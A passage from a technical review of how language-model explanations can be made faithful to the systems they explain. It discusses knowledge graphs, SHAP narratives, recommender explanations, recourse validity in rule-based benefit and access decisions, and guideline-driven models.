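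The basic models use 18 inputs, such as age, urine output and oxygen saturation. The researchers added two kinds of information from the graph. One is a list of 32 numbers that summarises where the patient's SNOMED codes lie in the graph. The other is a count of the codes in each of several broad categories. They trained the models on 9,294 intensive-care stays and tested them on 3,951.

The table shows the AUC, the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing would score 0.5.

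| Prediction model | 18 inputs | With the graph |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Neural network | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Autoencoder | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Support vector machine | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The graph raised the range from 0.71–0.74 to 0.74–0.77. It also made the categories of a patient's diagnoses inputs to the model, so a faithful explanation can cite them when they influenced the prediction. In most other systems, the same facts would only be background.

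The language model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, receives five kinds of evidence:

- the most important inputs according to SHAP, with their directions
- the patient's measurements, marked as normal or abnormal
- SNOMED concepts, which a search restricted to this patient's codes retrieves
- a hand-made knowledge base with typical thresholds for the 18 inputs
- the patient's clinical notes

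Ordinary Python code writes the text for the first two. The SHAP results describe the prediction model, but the thresholds come from the medical literature. For instance, the knowledge base lists a blood urea nitrogen of 43 mg/dL or more as a warning sign, but the prediction model may respond at a different level.

The prompt instructs the language model to present each kind of evidence in a separate section, then write an interpretation that combines them, without mentioning SHAP. In one interpretation, the language model wrote that high urea suggests cardiorenal syndrome, a combined failure of heart and kidneys. This might help a doctor, but a SHAP value for urea can't show that the prediction model detected a syndrome. Readers of the interpretation also can't easily separate what the prediction was based on from the medical commentary.

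### Who gave the human-aligned scores

Chandrasekaran and colleagues report "human-aligned" scores of 0.807 for the narratives and 0.558 for a plain text version of the SHAP values. However, a second language model, gpt-oss-20b, gave these scores. An assessment by clinicians is still future work. Each total is the average of four scores from 0 to 1:

| Judged quality | SHAP as text | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
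| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Help in making sense of the case | 0.270 | 0.793 |
| Average | 0.558 | 0.807 |

The two versions score almost equally on faithfulness, which accounts for less than 1% of the difference in their averages. The rest comes from the narratives being more plausible, more useful and easier to make sense of. The judge had no access to the prediction model, so the faithfulness score measures only whether the text reflects the evidence in the prompt.

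The researchers generated the narrative 30 times from the same evidence, so the spread of the scores reflects variation between runs, not between patients.

They also measured SHAP-mass coverage, which is the share of the total attribution that belongs to inputs the narrative mentions:

coverage = Σ |φᵢ| over the important inputs mentioned / Σ |φᵢ| over all important inputs

If three inputs have SHAP values of 0.30, −0.15 and 0.05 and the text mentions the first two, coverage is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90. The narratives had a coverage of 0.942. An input counts as covered if the text names it, even if the text gets its direction wrong. The narratives scored only 0.718 on a stricter measure, the share of required inputs for which the name, value and direction were all correct.

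The coverage score also leaves out the 32 numbers from the graph, because nobody can translate them into a clinical concept. These numbers improved the predictions, so both the explanation and the test of its completeness omit part of what the model uses.

None of these scores isolates the effect of the ontology (here SNOMED CT, a formal system of concepts) on the explanations. The narratives draw on all five kinds of evidence and the comparison text only on SHAP, so the clinical notes or the prose style could account for the improvement. Testing the ontology's effect would require removing only the SNOMED concepts while keeping the prediction model and the rest of the prompt the same. Chandrasekaran and colleagues removed the ontology from the prediction models but report no such test for the explanations.

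### Explaining language models with a graph of common sense

*XplainLLM* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea earlier to language models' own answers. For multiple-choice questions about everyday life, it retrieved related concepts from ConceptNet, a graph of common-sense knowledge. It then trained a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each link, to predict the answer from these concepts and the language model's internal representation of the question.

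The concepts with the largest weights became the "reason-elements". GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 used these to explain why the model had chosen its answer and why it had rejected the others. The dataset contains 24,204 explanations for two models, Llama-3-8B and RoBERTa-large.

The weights describe the new network, which has access to ConceptNet. The original language model might have reached its answer without using any of those concepts. The new network is a surrogate, and the explanations may be faithful only to it.

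The second part of the system is even less closely tied to the model whose answer is being explained. When another model, such as GPT-4, has to explain its answer, the system finds similar questions in the dataset and puts their explanations in the prompt as examples. Those explanations are about Llama-3-8B's answers, so they aren't evidence of how GPT-4 answered the new question.

Chen and colleagues compared five models with and without these examples on 20 questions. GPT-4-turbo scored the explanations for faithfulness on a five-point scale. The score rose for three models, by up to 0.38 points, and fell for the other two, by up to 0.15. This is very weak evidence of any effect on faithfulness, because there were so few questions and a language model did the scoring.

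Their survey of 50 members of the public shows why readers' ratings can't replace such a test. Participants rated explanations of correct answers 0.87 out of 1 for accuracy, but explanations of wrong answers 0.64. An explanation can be accurate about why a model made a mistake, so the participants were probably judging, at least in part, whether the answer itself made sense.

### Recommendations with and without a graph

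Research on recommender systems provides clearer comparisons. The stakes are lower than in lending, but the problem is similar, since the language model has to explain why a system picked a book, film or restaurant.

Wang (2026), in *Beyond Factual Correctness*, tested a system called PURE on three datasets, using two measures. The first is the share of features in an explanation that the item doesn't have, such as a terrace at a restaurant without one. The second is the share that doesn't fit the user's tastes, judging by past reviews and by similarity in meaning to features the user liked. Each cell lists the two shares in that order.

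| Evidence for the language model | Books | Films and TV | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 42.5% / 45.2% | 38.2% / 41.5% | 35.6% / 39.8% |
| Unselected graph facts | 11.5% / 38.5% | 9.5% / 32.2% | 12.5% / 29.5% |
| Selected graph facts | 9.8% / 16.8% | 8.2% / 14.5% | 7.3% / 12.1% |

Adding the graph reduced false features by about two thirds to three quarters, but the share of features that didn't fit the user fell much less. Most of that improvement came from selecting the facts.

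PURE selects facts from the graph partly by preferring nodes with few links. It gives each node a score of (d + ε)^−α, where d is the node's number of links, α sets the strength of the penalty for having many links and ε is a small constant. With α = 1, a genre with 2,000 links scores about 0.0005, while an author with 20 links scores about 0.05, a hundred times more. PURE also prefers nodes whose neighbours are on related subjects and nodes close to the user's interests.

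Wang describes both measures as aspects of faithfulness, but they measure factual accuracy and fit with the user's preferences, and neither tests why the recommender chose the item. In one of Wang's examples, a user who likes warm, comforting films is recommended a prison drama, with an explanation that praises its realistic suffering. An explanation about hope and redemption would suit this user better. But if the recommender chose the film because it was popular, both explanations give the wrong reason, and the second is more convincing. A lender that selected facts this way would give applicants the reasons they were most likely to accept, even if those weren't the reasons for the decision.

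Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Refer*, start from a neural network's prediction of what a user will choose. They train the network on a graph of past purchases, then learn a weight for each type of link so that the network still makes the same prediction when unimportant links have little influence. A shortest-path search over the remaining links finds routes from the user to the item. For example, a user who watched *Iron Man* is linked to *Doctor Strange* through another person who watched both.

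Such a path is evidence about the network, so it can support a faithful explanation if the network makes the recommendations. If a company uses a different recommender, the network is only a surrogate for it. The search also favors short paths that avoid nodes with many links. These paths are easier to read, but they may leave out a popular film that influenced the prediction.

The language model is then prompted to explain why the user would enjoy the item. This is a question about the user, so the model could answer it well from the profiles alone and ignore the path. In Wang's tests on books, only 11.2% of the features produced by Li and colleagues' method were false, but 45.5% didn't fit the user. Neither figure measures how well the method's explanations match the network.

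Outside recommendation, Hoang and colleagues tested their machining graph on 155 questions about topics such as drill sizes and cutting speeds. With the graph, a small Llama 3 model gained 25 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions and matched GPT-4o. This is a large gain in factual accuracy, but the test doesn't measure faithfulness, because the questions are about machining, not a decision that another system made.

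A comparison can also fail to show what the graph contributes. *OntoKG-EQ* (2026) discusses a study by Ahmad and Khan in which removing graph retrieval did not change scores for word overlap with a reference answer, but removed all traceable evidence. A lender that tested its letters only by their similarity to good letters could therefore switch off the graph without noticing that this evidence was gone.

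Robotics researchers are beginning to use similar methods. *KG-Retailbot* (Xu, Yuan and Dogramadzi, 2026) compares ways of explaining a shop robot's situation to its users, including a chatbot based on a knowledge graph. *Why the Robot Said No* (Sobczak and Kelesoglu, 2026) addresses robots whose plans come from a language model. When a robot refuses an order, developers can directly test whether its explanation is faithful. If the explanation is that a cup contains hot liquid, they can delete the triple that states this and run the planner again. If the robot still refuses, the refusal didn't depend on that fact alone, even though the fact may be true.

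### Missing and outdated triples

A missing triple can mean that something is false or that nobody has recorded it. Bayer and colleagues' system confused the two when asked whether picking up screws or placing them was easier. It chose picking, partly because the graph linked no models to that task. GPT-4o interpreted this to mean that the task might not need advanced modelling, but perhaps nobody had built a model or added one to the graph yet. Similarly, a lender's assistant could write that an applicant has no past defaults when the credit record hasn't arrived. Storing "none found" and "not yet checked" as explicit facts in the graph can prevent this error.

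A language model may also fill gaps in the graph from its general training. For *X-KGRank*, Rajpurohit and Patel (2026) built a film graph that contains only ratings, genres and links between films that the same people rated. When Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters explained a recommendation of the thriller *52 Pick-Up*, it invented a director, a cast member and a year. The graph contains no directors or casts, so it could not be used to correct or detect the wrong names. The researchers' automatic quality score, which rewards features such as length and keywords, still averaged 0.97 for this model, slightly above the 0.94 for a larger model that got its facts right in the examples they checked.

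Outdated triples are harder to notice because they used to be true. Suppose the lender raises the maximum term for car loans from 36 to 48 months a week after a refusal. A letter explaining that refusal should cite the old limit, even though letters about next month's applications should cite the new one. If the lender overwrites the triple, it loses the evidence for its past decisions. The graph should therefore store the dates between which each rule applied and the model version each attribution came from.

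### True facts that give the wrong reason

A retrieved fact can be current and correct but irrelevant to the decision. In another example from Rajpurohit and Patel, a user wanted a mind-bending thriller with unexpected plot twists. A text search over titles and genre tags found *What Lies Beneath*, which fits the request, and *Twister*, a disaster film about tornadoes also tagged "thriller".

The system then searched the graph for evidence to put in the explanations and found the same path for both films: the user had given *Girl, Interrupted* four stars, and another viewer had given it three. As printed, the path doesn't reach either recommended film. Because the path was the same for a good and a bad recommendation, it can't explain why the system chose either one. The language model then repeated the request, calling *Twister* a mind-bending thriller with unexpected plot twists.

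The search had actually matched the request with the film's title and genre tags. An explanation that mentioned this match would have been less impressive but faithful, and the user could have spotted the mistake immediately. Retrieval therefore has to start from whatever produced the decision, in this case the text search. Requiring a path from the graph in every explanation doesn't ensure this.

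In lending, the 36-month limit could replace the model's reason in the same way, because it's simple, official and easy to check. An applicant with a grade of D who relied on that explanation could choose a shorter term, reapply and be refused again.

Domain facts can be given more safely as reasons for a decision when the system used the knowledge graph to make it. In *A hybrid knowledge graph-based XAI approach to process analysis*, Füßl and Nissen describe a system that finds weaknesses in business processes and suggests improvements. It derives its results by following links in a knowledge graph, then explains them by reconstructing the path it followed. Any domain fact on that path therefore helped produce the result.

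## Supplying the decision's own rules and reasons

When a system decides by written rules, a program can apply those rules to any combination of facts and record the result. From these results, developers can calculate which facts led to a refusal, so they can compute whether an explanation is faithful instead of estimating it. Many decisions about public benefits and access to computer systems follow such rules.

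*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) shows that an explanation can state the rules correctly and still be bad advice. In one test case, a family in the United States applies for public housing. Its assets are above the limit, and it owns a home it could live in. Under Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) rules, either fact alone bars admission.

Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, had the rules and the application in its prompt. It wrote that the family's assets exceeded the limit of $100,000 and cited the right regulation. But the home also disqualifies the family, so they will be refused again if they bring their assets under the limit and reapply.

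### Minimal sufficient reasons

The family's income is low enough and nobody in it has a disqualifying history, so the decision depends on two facts:

| Assets | Suitable home | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Above the limit | Yes | Refuse |
| Under the limit | Yes | Refuse |
| Above the limit | No | Refuse |
| Under the limit | No | Admit |

In the family's case, shown in the first row, changing either fact alone doesn't reverse the decision, as with the loan applicant whose grade and income were each low enough on its own for a refusal.

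A set of facts is sufficient for a refusal if the rules require refusal in every possible case with those facts. It is a minimal sufficient reason if no smaller part of it is sufficient. The family's refusal has two such reasons, the excess assets and the suitable home. The two facts together are sufficient but not minimal, because either one alone is enough.

A reason can contain several facts that are sufficient only together. Under the food assistance rules, for example, a student may be ineligible because she is enrolled at least half-time and meets none of the student exemptions.

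### Recourse validity

Arunkumar calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites, with the request itself unchanged, would reverse the decision. In symbols, let x be the refused case, D the decision function and Δ the cited facts that aren't part of the request. Then

RV = 1 if there is a case y that differs from x only in Δ and has D(y) = allow

and RV = 0 otherwise. The letter about the family's assets scores 0.

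The result can depend on which facts count as part of the request. In an invented example, a lender refuses loans of more than 36 months to anyone with a grade of D, and also to anyone with a low income. An applicant with a D and a low income asks for 48 months. A shorter term would get her a loan, but she may need 48 months to afford the payments. If the term counts as part of her request, she has to change both her grade and her income to get the loan. The developer therefore has to decide which facts belong to the request before computing anything.

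### Why one correct reason can fail

With the request fixed, an explanation is recourse-valid exactly when it cites at least one changeable fact from every minimal sufficient reason. Mathematicians call a set with this property a hitting set. The housing case shows why the rule holds:

1. Suppose the letter cites only the assets. The other reason, the suitable home, stays in place however the assets change.
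2. The home is sufficient for refusal whatever the other facts are, so no change to the assets can help. Any explanation that misses a reason fails in the same way.
3. Now suppose the letter cites both facts, and assume that no change to them would help. The family's remaining facts, such as its income, would then be sufficient for refusal.
4. Remove facts from this remaining set one at a time for as long as it stays sufficient. The result is a minimal sufficient reason that includes neither the assets nor the home.
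5. But the family's only minimal sufficient reasons are the assets and the home. The assumption must be false, so some change to the two cited facts leads to admission.

The same argument works for any rules, provided that the request alone doesn't guarantee refusal. If it does, no explanation can give recourse.

*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) had already proved the general link between the reasons for a decision and the changes that would reverse it, and *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) traces this link to Raymond Reiter's work on diagnosing faults. Arunkumar uses the link to predict when a language model's explanation will fail. If a refusal has several reasons with no facts in common, an explanation that gives only one of them always fails. If all the reasons share a fact that can be changed, giving any one of them in full is enough.

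### Seven rule systems

Arunkumar turned seven sets of rules into programs. Two control access to documents and to a code repository, two decide which software containers may run on a server cluster, and three cover US food assistance (SNAP), student aid and public housing. Each program takes at most ten input facts, few enough to run it on every possible case.

| Rule system | Refusals | Refusals with two or more reasons | Of these, no single reason gives recourse |
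|---|---|---|---|
| Document access | 4,504 | 1,900 | 95% |
| Code repository | 336 | 16 | 0% |
| Allowed software sources | 448 | 192 | 100% |
| Privileged containers | 276 | 56 | 100% |
| Food assistance | 3,108 | 2,176 | 95% |
| Student aid | 3,428 | 3,246 | 99.8% |
| Public housing | 2,292 | 2,204 | 100% |

The code repository is the exception because every reason for a refusal there includes the same fact about the user's role. Rare combinations of facts count as much as common ones in the percentages, so they aren't rates among real applicants.

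For each system, Arunkumar drew 30 refusals with several reasons and 30 with one, making 420 across all systems. Twenty language models explained them. The standard prompt contained the request, the decision, the rules and an instruction to write two to four sentences for the audit log, the record that staff keep of decisions. Each model answered every prompt five times. Including the other prompts described below, this produced 141,750 explanations.

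The program also needs a list of the facts each explanation cites as reasons. Qwen3-14B, itself one of the 20 models, produced these lists. As a check, one person labelled 200 explanations by hand. The two sets of labels led to the same verdict on recourse 95% of the time. In eight of the nine disagreements, the automatic labels led to the verdict more favourable to the explanation.

### Which models gave recourse

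In the 210 cases selected because they had several reasons, the 11 smallest models (8 to 21 billion parameters) gave recourse in 23% to 70% of their explanations. Four larger open models did so in 44% to 97%, and five commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 92% to 99%. Gemma-3-12B had the lowest rate, 23%, which is only slightly above the 18% expected from citing the same number of facts at random.

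The number of reasons greatly affected the share of explanations that were recourse-valid. The table shows the average share, with the request held fixed when counting reasons. "Reasoning" refers to four open models that worked through the problem before answering.

| Reasons | Smallest models | Reasoning | Commercial | Facts that must change, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
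| 2 | 59% | 97% | 99% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 33% | 92% | 98% | 2.9 |
| 4 or more | 12% | 76% | 84% | 4.5 |

Reasoning helped a lot. Three of the four open models without reasoning, and the fourth at low reasoning effort, gave recourse in only 40% to 77% of the cases with several reasons. With full reasoning, all four reached 89% to 99%. But the last row covers only 34 cases, and even there the better models left necessary facts out of about a fifth of their explanations. More reasoning effort raised Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 76% to 93% on these cases, but Claude Haiku 4.5 only from 76% to 78%.

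Part of the difficulty is fitting four or five facts into a short note. Real letters can face a similar constraint. Arunkumar notes that guidance for US lenders advises against giving more than four reasons, because a longer list is unlikely to help the applicant. If five rules each bar a loan, a lender that follows this advice will leave one out.

### What the extra knowledge changes

The experiment also tested different kinds of grounding. It tried the most versions of the prompt on three small models. Each cell gives the share of explanations that were recourse-valid, then the precision, the share of cited facts that belonged to any reason for the refusal.

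| Prompt | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 40% / 88% | 23% / 90% | 31% / 75% |
| Rules, asked what to change | 34% / 92% | 25% / 93% | 29% / 72% |
| Rules, asked for every rule | 79% / 89% | 84% / 75% | 55% / 68% |
| No rules, asked for every reason | 71% / 75% | 81% / 69% | 55% / 68% |
| Rules and the smallest change | 90% / 96% | 79% / 96% | 58% / 90% |
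| Rules and every reason | 98% / 98% | 99.7% / 86% | 87% / 87% |

Arunkumar removed the rules from the standard prompt for ten of the small models. Their explanations became less faithful, with the share that named a reason the rules had actually applied falling by 11 to 30 percentage points. The effect on recourse validity varied by model, from a fall of 19 points for Gemma-4-12B to a rise of 29 points for Gemma-3-12B.

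A model can score higher on recourse validity with less information because the measure never penalises extra facts. An explanation that cites every changeable fact in the application always passes, unless no change could help. Without the rules, Gemma-3-12B probably listed more facts that looked suspicious, and some of them happened to be the right ones. Recourse validity therefore doesn't measure faithfulness, and it needs to be paired with a measure such as precision.

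Gemma-4-31B, the only larger model tested without the rules, depended on them much more. Without them, its recourse validity fell from 97% to 58% overall and from 100% to 15% on public housing. A capable model can evidently work out several reasons from the rules, but its general knowledge doesn't replace the rules.

Adding a one-sentence instruction to name every rule behind the refusal raised the scores of all 14 open models that had scored below 90%, by between 14 and 61 points. The commercial models had little room to improve and gained at most five points. With the instruction, the 11 small models cited 4.6 facts on average, up from 3.3, and precision fell for ten of them.

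Asking the three models in the table for every reason worked almost as well without the rules as with them, so most of their improvement came from that request. The rules mainly raised the precision of Qwen3-14B's list, from 75% to 89%.

**The smallest change supplied.** The program computed the smallest set of facts whose change would reverse the decision and added it to the prompt. Precision was at least 90% for all three models, but recourse validity varied widely. If an explanation omits one fact from this set, changing the facts it cites no longer reverses the decision, unless it cites another fact that covers the same reason. Some apparent omissions were errors in the automatic labels, which in 2% to 8% of explanations missed a fact that the text named word for word.

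Adding the full list of minimal sufficient reasons gave the best recourse validity for each model, 95% on average. An agency that owns its rules can produce this list automatically, and a reviewer can check the letter against it. Precision was only 86% or 87% for two of the models, so some facts in their explanations had no part in the refusal. Arunkumar didn't test whether the list would help the commercial models in cases with four or more reasons.

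In computer security, listing every reason for a decision tells an attacker more about the rules. The case for listing them all is stronger when a family has lost months of housing assistance because of an incomplete letter.

### Why checking the reasons isn't enough

Most tests of faithfulness would pass the letter about the family's assets, because the reason it gives is correct. They would also pass a letter that cites both the assets and the home, so their results don't show which letter will help.

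Arunkumar measured how well such checks separate recourse-valid explanations from the rest, using the AUROC, the same measure as the AUC reported earlier. In cases with several reasons, checking whether an explanation named a reason that applied gave an AUROC of 0.49, no better than chance. In single-reason cases, the same check gave 0.93 for small models, because naming the only reason is then enough.

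Explanations that gave exactly one reason in full were recourse-valid 49% of the time, only slightly more often than those that gave none in full (48%). An explanation can be recourse-valid without giving any reason in full because a reason may contain several facts, and citing one fact from each reason is enough for recourse.

Language models used as judges were also poor at telling correct reasons from incorrect ones. Three of them rated the reasons in 84% to 89% of explanations as correct, with AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.62. When judging whether changing the cited facts would get the request approved, GPT-6 Luna reached an AUROC of 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B only 0.67. An organisation would need to test its judge on some cases with computed answers to find out whether it is good enough.

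*RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in a wider test, in which six language models justified their own rule-based decisions about policies, contracts, regulations and basketball transactions. On average, 40.2% of the correct decisions came with an incomplete justification. The best of 17 automatic evaluators detected these incomplete justifications with an AUROC of only 0.58.

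### Whether the advice works as written

Recourse validity requires only that some change to the cited facts would change the decision. An explanation can meet this requirement and still recommend a different change, or none. Arunkumar therefore used Qwen3-14B to extract the exact changes each explanation proposed, then ran the rules on the altered case.

When the prompt asked what the person should change, the three small models proposed a usable change in 81% to 86% of explanations, but following the advice exactly led to approval in only 17% to 21%. Even among recourse-valid explanations, the advice worked in 59% to 64%.

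When the prompt listed the smallest set of facts to change and their current values, the advice worked in 30% to 69% of explanations. This is surprisingly low, but the models still had to work out the new values. A better prompt would state that the family's assets must be under the limit and that the family must no longer own a suitable home.

In a further test, 13 models wrote directly to the applicant at any length. Their advice worked in 8% to 56% of explanations, although 37% to 95% were recourse-valid. Nobody has checked the extraction of proposed changes by hand, so the figures for working advice are less certain than those for recourse validity.

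### Finding a reason by asking questions

An organisation that does not want to put its rules in a prompt, for example because they protect it against attacks, could let a language model query them instead. In *Procedure without Judgment*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested this on a gateway that allows or blocks the actions of AI agents, such as sending an email. The gateway has ten input facts and 124,416 possible cases.

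The language model receives one case and its outcome but not the rules. It has 30 turns to find a minimal sufficient reason. In each turn it can either change some facts and get the new decision, or use an exact checker to test whether a set of facts is sufficient.

A simple procedure, the deletion algorithm, always succeeds with one check per fact. Applied to the housing case, it would go like this:

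| Fact to remove | Facts that remain | Still sufficient? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | Assets, home, history | Yes | Remove it |
| Excess assets | Home, history | Yes | Remove it |
| Suitable home | History | No | Keep it |
| Clean history | Home | Yes | Remove it |

The answer is the suitable home. For the gateway, the algorithm needs ten checks.

Claude Haiku 4.5 found an exact minimal reason in 58% of 120 cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 16%. Their most common mistake was including one fact too many. An instruction to remove unnecessary facts raised these figures to 75% and 43%. Claude Sonnet 5 reached only 50%, mainly because it gave 55 answers in the wrong format, which counted as failures. All these models ran without extended reasoning.

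Arunkumar and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, on 2,000 worked examples of the deletion algorithm. The trained model found an exact reason in 92% of 64 new cases from the gateway. On three other sets of rules, its answers were still sufficient 94% of the time but minimal only 48%. It had learned to make about ten checks, and did so even when a case had only three facts. Claude Haiku 4.5, when told to remove unnecessary facts, solved all 47 cases it tried from these rule sets.

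Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, didn't fix the problem. After this training, another version of the small model, which had first learned from larger models' examples, went from 53% to 56% on the gateway, a difference well within chance. It also began using all 30 turns on sufficiency checks. This happened even though the exact checker scored the answers without error.

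There is little point in training a language model to imitate the algorithm in order to write a letter to an applicant. If an exact checker exists, a program can run the ten checks and pass the result to the language model to put into words.

The algorithm also stops after finding one reason. If it had tried to remove the suitable home before the assets, it would have returned the assets instead. Either answer gets full marks in this test, but the family would be refused again if it fixed only that problem. The program therefore has to find every reason, or at least a set of changes that covers them all.

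### Simplified rules and real ones

The housing program is exact about its own rules, but they are simpler than the law. eCFR's *Restriction on assistance to families based on assets*, the online regulation, exempts victims of domestic violence and families offering their home for sale, among others. A home also doesn't count as suitable if the family shows that it is too small, unsafe or too far from work. The benchmark reduces all this to a single fact, so it can't test whether a letter mentions that putting the home up for sale might lift the restriction on assistance.

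The two facts are also connected in reality. According to eCFR's *Definitions*, a family's net assets generally include real estate it can legally sell. A family with $60,000 in savings and a $90,000 home would still have about $150,000 after selling the home, so it would remain above the limit. Giving the home away wouldn't help immediately either, because the agency must count assets the family disposed of below market value in the previous two years. The benchmark lets each fact change without affecting the other, so an explanation can be recourse-valid there even if the family has no practical way to follow it.

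The limit has also changed. The regulation sets it at $100,000, adjusted annually for inflation, and HUD (2024) gives $105,574 for 2026. Gemma-4-12B's letter would therefore give a family with $103,000 the wrong limit.

An agency may not apply the written rule yet. According to HUD's *Notice PIH 2026-15* (2026), the department will enforce the remaining provisions of the law behind these limits from 1 January 2027 for most housing agencies.

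In 86% of the benchmark's public housing refusals with several reasons, applicants are barred by facts they can't change, such as immigration status or a lifetime sex-offender registration. The basic measure of recourse validity doesn't account for this. Arunkumar also computed a stricter version that holds such facts fixed, but it covers only seven of the 30 sampled housing cases. The study didn't measure whether the models tell the remaining applicants that no change would help.

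Exact answers are also available for only a few deciding systems. The programs here use a few facts, each with a few possible values, whereas a lender's random forest may take exact incomes and balances, which produce too many cases to list. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) compute exact answers for a different kind of system that makes a sequence of decisions with uncertain results. They tested whether language models could correctly answer questions such as which move is best on a slippery grid. The best of three open models passed 85% of the tests, and the smallest did worse than guessing. Their method needs a complete formal description of the environment, which a bank doesn't have for its borrowers.

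Benefit decisions look like the best candidates, but they don't always follow rules alone. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2025) studies food assistance in California, where automated screening can be combined with a caseworker's discretion. It uses a logic solver to check explanations from 50 real appeal cases against the regulations. The solver tests whether the stated reason can legally justify the decision, so a letter that gave only one of two valid reasons could pass. Where a caseworker used discretion, a program can't calculate which other facts would have changed the decision.

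## Building the structure into the model

Exact rule systems work because somebody has already reduced each case to a few clear facts. But many decisions start from free text, such as a borrower's email or a patient's record. Developers can still design the deciding system so that it must use a guideline or a graph to reach its answer. The heart-failure model in NEURON did this in part, by taking categories from a medical ontology as inputs.

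When the structure is built into the model, the explanation can list the steps that produced the answer. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, call such explanations "faithful by construction". The phrase is accurate for the structured steps, but it doesn't cover the work that a language model usually does before or after them.

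### A threshold for each guideline condition

Sheth and colleagues (2022) suggested training models to recover the guideline that human annotators followed as well as the labels they chose. Roy, Zi and colleagues (2023), in *Process Knowledge-infused Learning for Clinician-friendly Explanations*, built such a system, PK-iL, for mental health assessments of social media posts. They used two clinical questionnaires, one for depression with nine conditions, such as trouble sleeping, and one for suicide risk with six conditions and four possible labels. These guidelines set out what an expert should check, unlike a process model mined from an event log.

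A language model turns the post and each condition into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The post counts as meeting a condition if the two embeddings are similar enough. A label applies if the post meets all of that label's conditions:

∏ⱼ 1[ S(e(x), e(Cⱼ)) ≥ θⱼ ] = 1

Here e(x) is the embedding of the post, e(Cⱼ) is the embedding of condition j, S measures their similarity, and θⱼ is the threshold for that condition. After fine-tuning the language model on the posts, the researchers search for the thresholds that best reproduce the experts' labels. This leaves only six or nine numbers to learn.

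In an invented example, a bank sorts emails from borrowers who want to pay late. Its guideline has two conditions, "the borrower's income has fallen" and "the fall is temporary". If an email meets both, the bank offers a payment pause. If it meets only the first, the bank offers a new repayment plan. All other emails get a standard reply.

| Email | Similarity to "income has fallen" (threshold 0.60) | Similarity to "the fall is temporary" (threshold 0.50) | Result |
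|---|---|---|---|
| "They cut my hours until March" | 0.71 | 0.66 | Payment pause |
| "I lost my job" | 0.80 | 0.35 | New repayment plan |
| "They didn't cut my hours, but I can't pay until March" | 0.69 | 0.62 | Payment pause |

The last result is wrong. This borrower still has all her hours, but her email shares so many words with the one in the first row that the embeddings are close. Training could correct the error by raising the first threshold to 0.70.

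With the thresholds in the table, the explanation "your email met both conditions" is faithful in the sense that the two conditions fully determine the result. If either similarity had been below its threshold, the bank wouldn't have offered her a pause. But the explanation doesn't cover why her email counted as meeting the first condition, which depends on embeddings that nobody can interpret. PK-iL splits each post into fragments of up to three sentences and marks the conditions each fragment meets, so a reader can see where the system found a condition, but not why.

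The hidden step can be unreliable. To create initial labels, Roy and colleagues applied the suicide-risk conditions to 448 Reddit posts with a fixed similarity threshold of 0.5. Three experts reviewed the results and edited the labels on 235 posts, recording which conditions applied. These posts became the new dataset.

Learning the thresholds improved on ordinary fine-tuning, but the most accurate system on both questionnaires didn't use similarities. It prompted Text-Davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, to judge whether each condition held, then applied the guideline to the answers. This method is simpler, but the reason for each yes or no is just as hidden.

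Roy and colleagues report 70% agreement with users, meaning that experts who had helped build the dataset found 70% of the PK-iL explanations beneficial. The figure was 47% for the other methods' explanations, which highlighted words according to the model's internal weights. The researchers told the experts that humans had written the PK-iL explanations and that language models had produced the others. They describe this as a control for bias, but it probably favoured PK-iL. The ratings also don't measure faithfulness. Among the explanations that the experts didn't find beneficial, the researchers noticed that the models had trouble telling casual remarks from serious ones, which is again a failure of the hidden step.

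### Conditions that don't mean what their names suggest

PK-iL resembles a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts human-readable concepts and then computes its answer from them. According to *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, 2026), explanations are faithful only if the model detects each concept accurately and the concept's score represents nothing else. The second condition fails when a score also carries other information that helps to predict the answer, a problem called leakage.

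*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) reports that models whose "concepts" are random words still predict much better than chance, which is a sign of leakage. An explanation from such a model could list the words that determined its answer, but their meanings would have nothing to do with the answer.

The same could happen at the bank. If it fine-tunes the embeddings on past decisions, an email's similarity to "income has fallen" could rise with anything common in emails from borrowers who got a pause, such as a polite tone. The bank could test for this by replacing its conditions with unrelated sentences and learning new thresholds. If the system stays almost as accurate, the original conditions probably don't mean what they seem to. The bank could also delete the sentence about reduced hours from an email and check whether the email still meets the "income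 has fallen" condition.

### Rules that decide after a language model has read the record

*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) separates reading from deciding more strictly. In its system, MedDEx, a language model reads a patient's record and fills in a fixed list of facts. A program calculates anything that can be derived from these facts, such as the stage of a cancer, and uses the result to follow the guideline's decision graph. The language model then writes a recommendation based on the branch the program reached.

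In one test on lung cancer cases, a rule-based program applied the guideline more accurately than language models did. Both received the same patient facts and the correct stage, and had to choose the part of the guideline that applied. The program's choice matched the reference in 79.9% of cases, compared with 59.5% for a language model that had the guideline's entry rules in its prompt. Asking the model to reason step by step gave 58.3%, and adding nine worked examples lowered this to 35.4%. All the language models in the study had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the gap may be smaller for the best current models.

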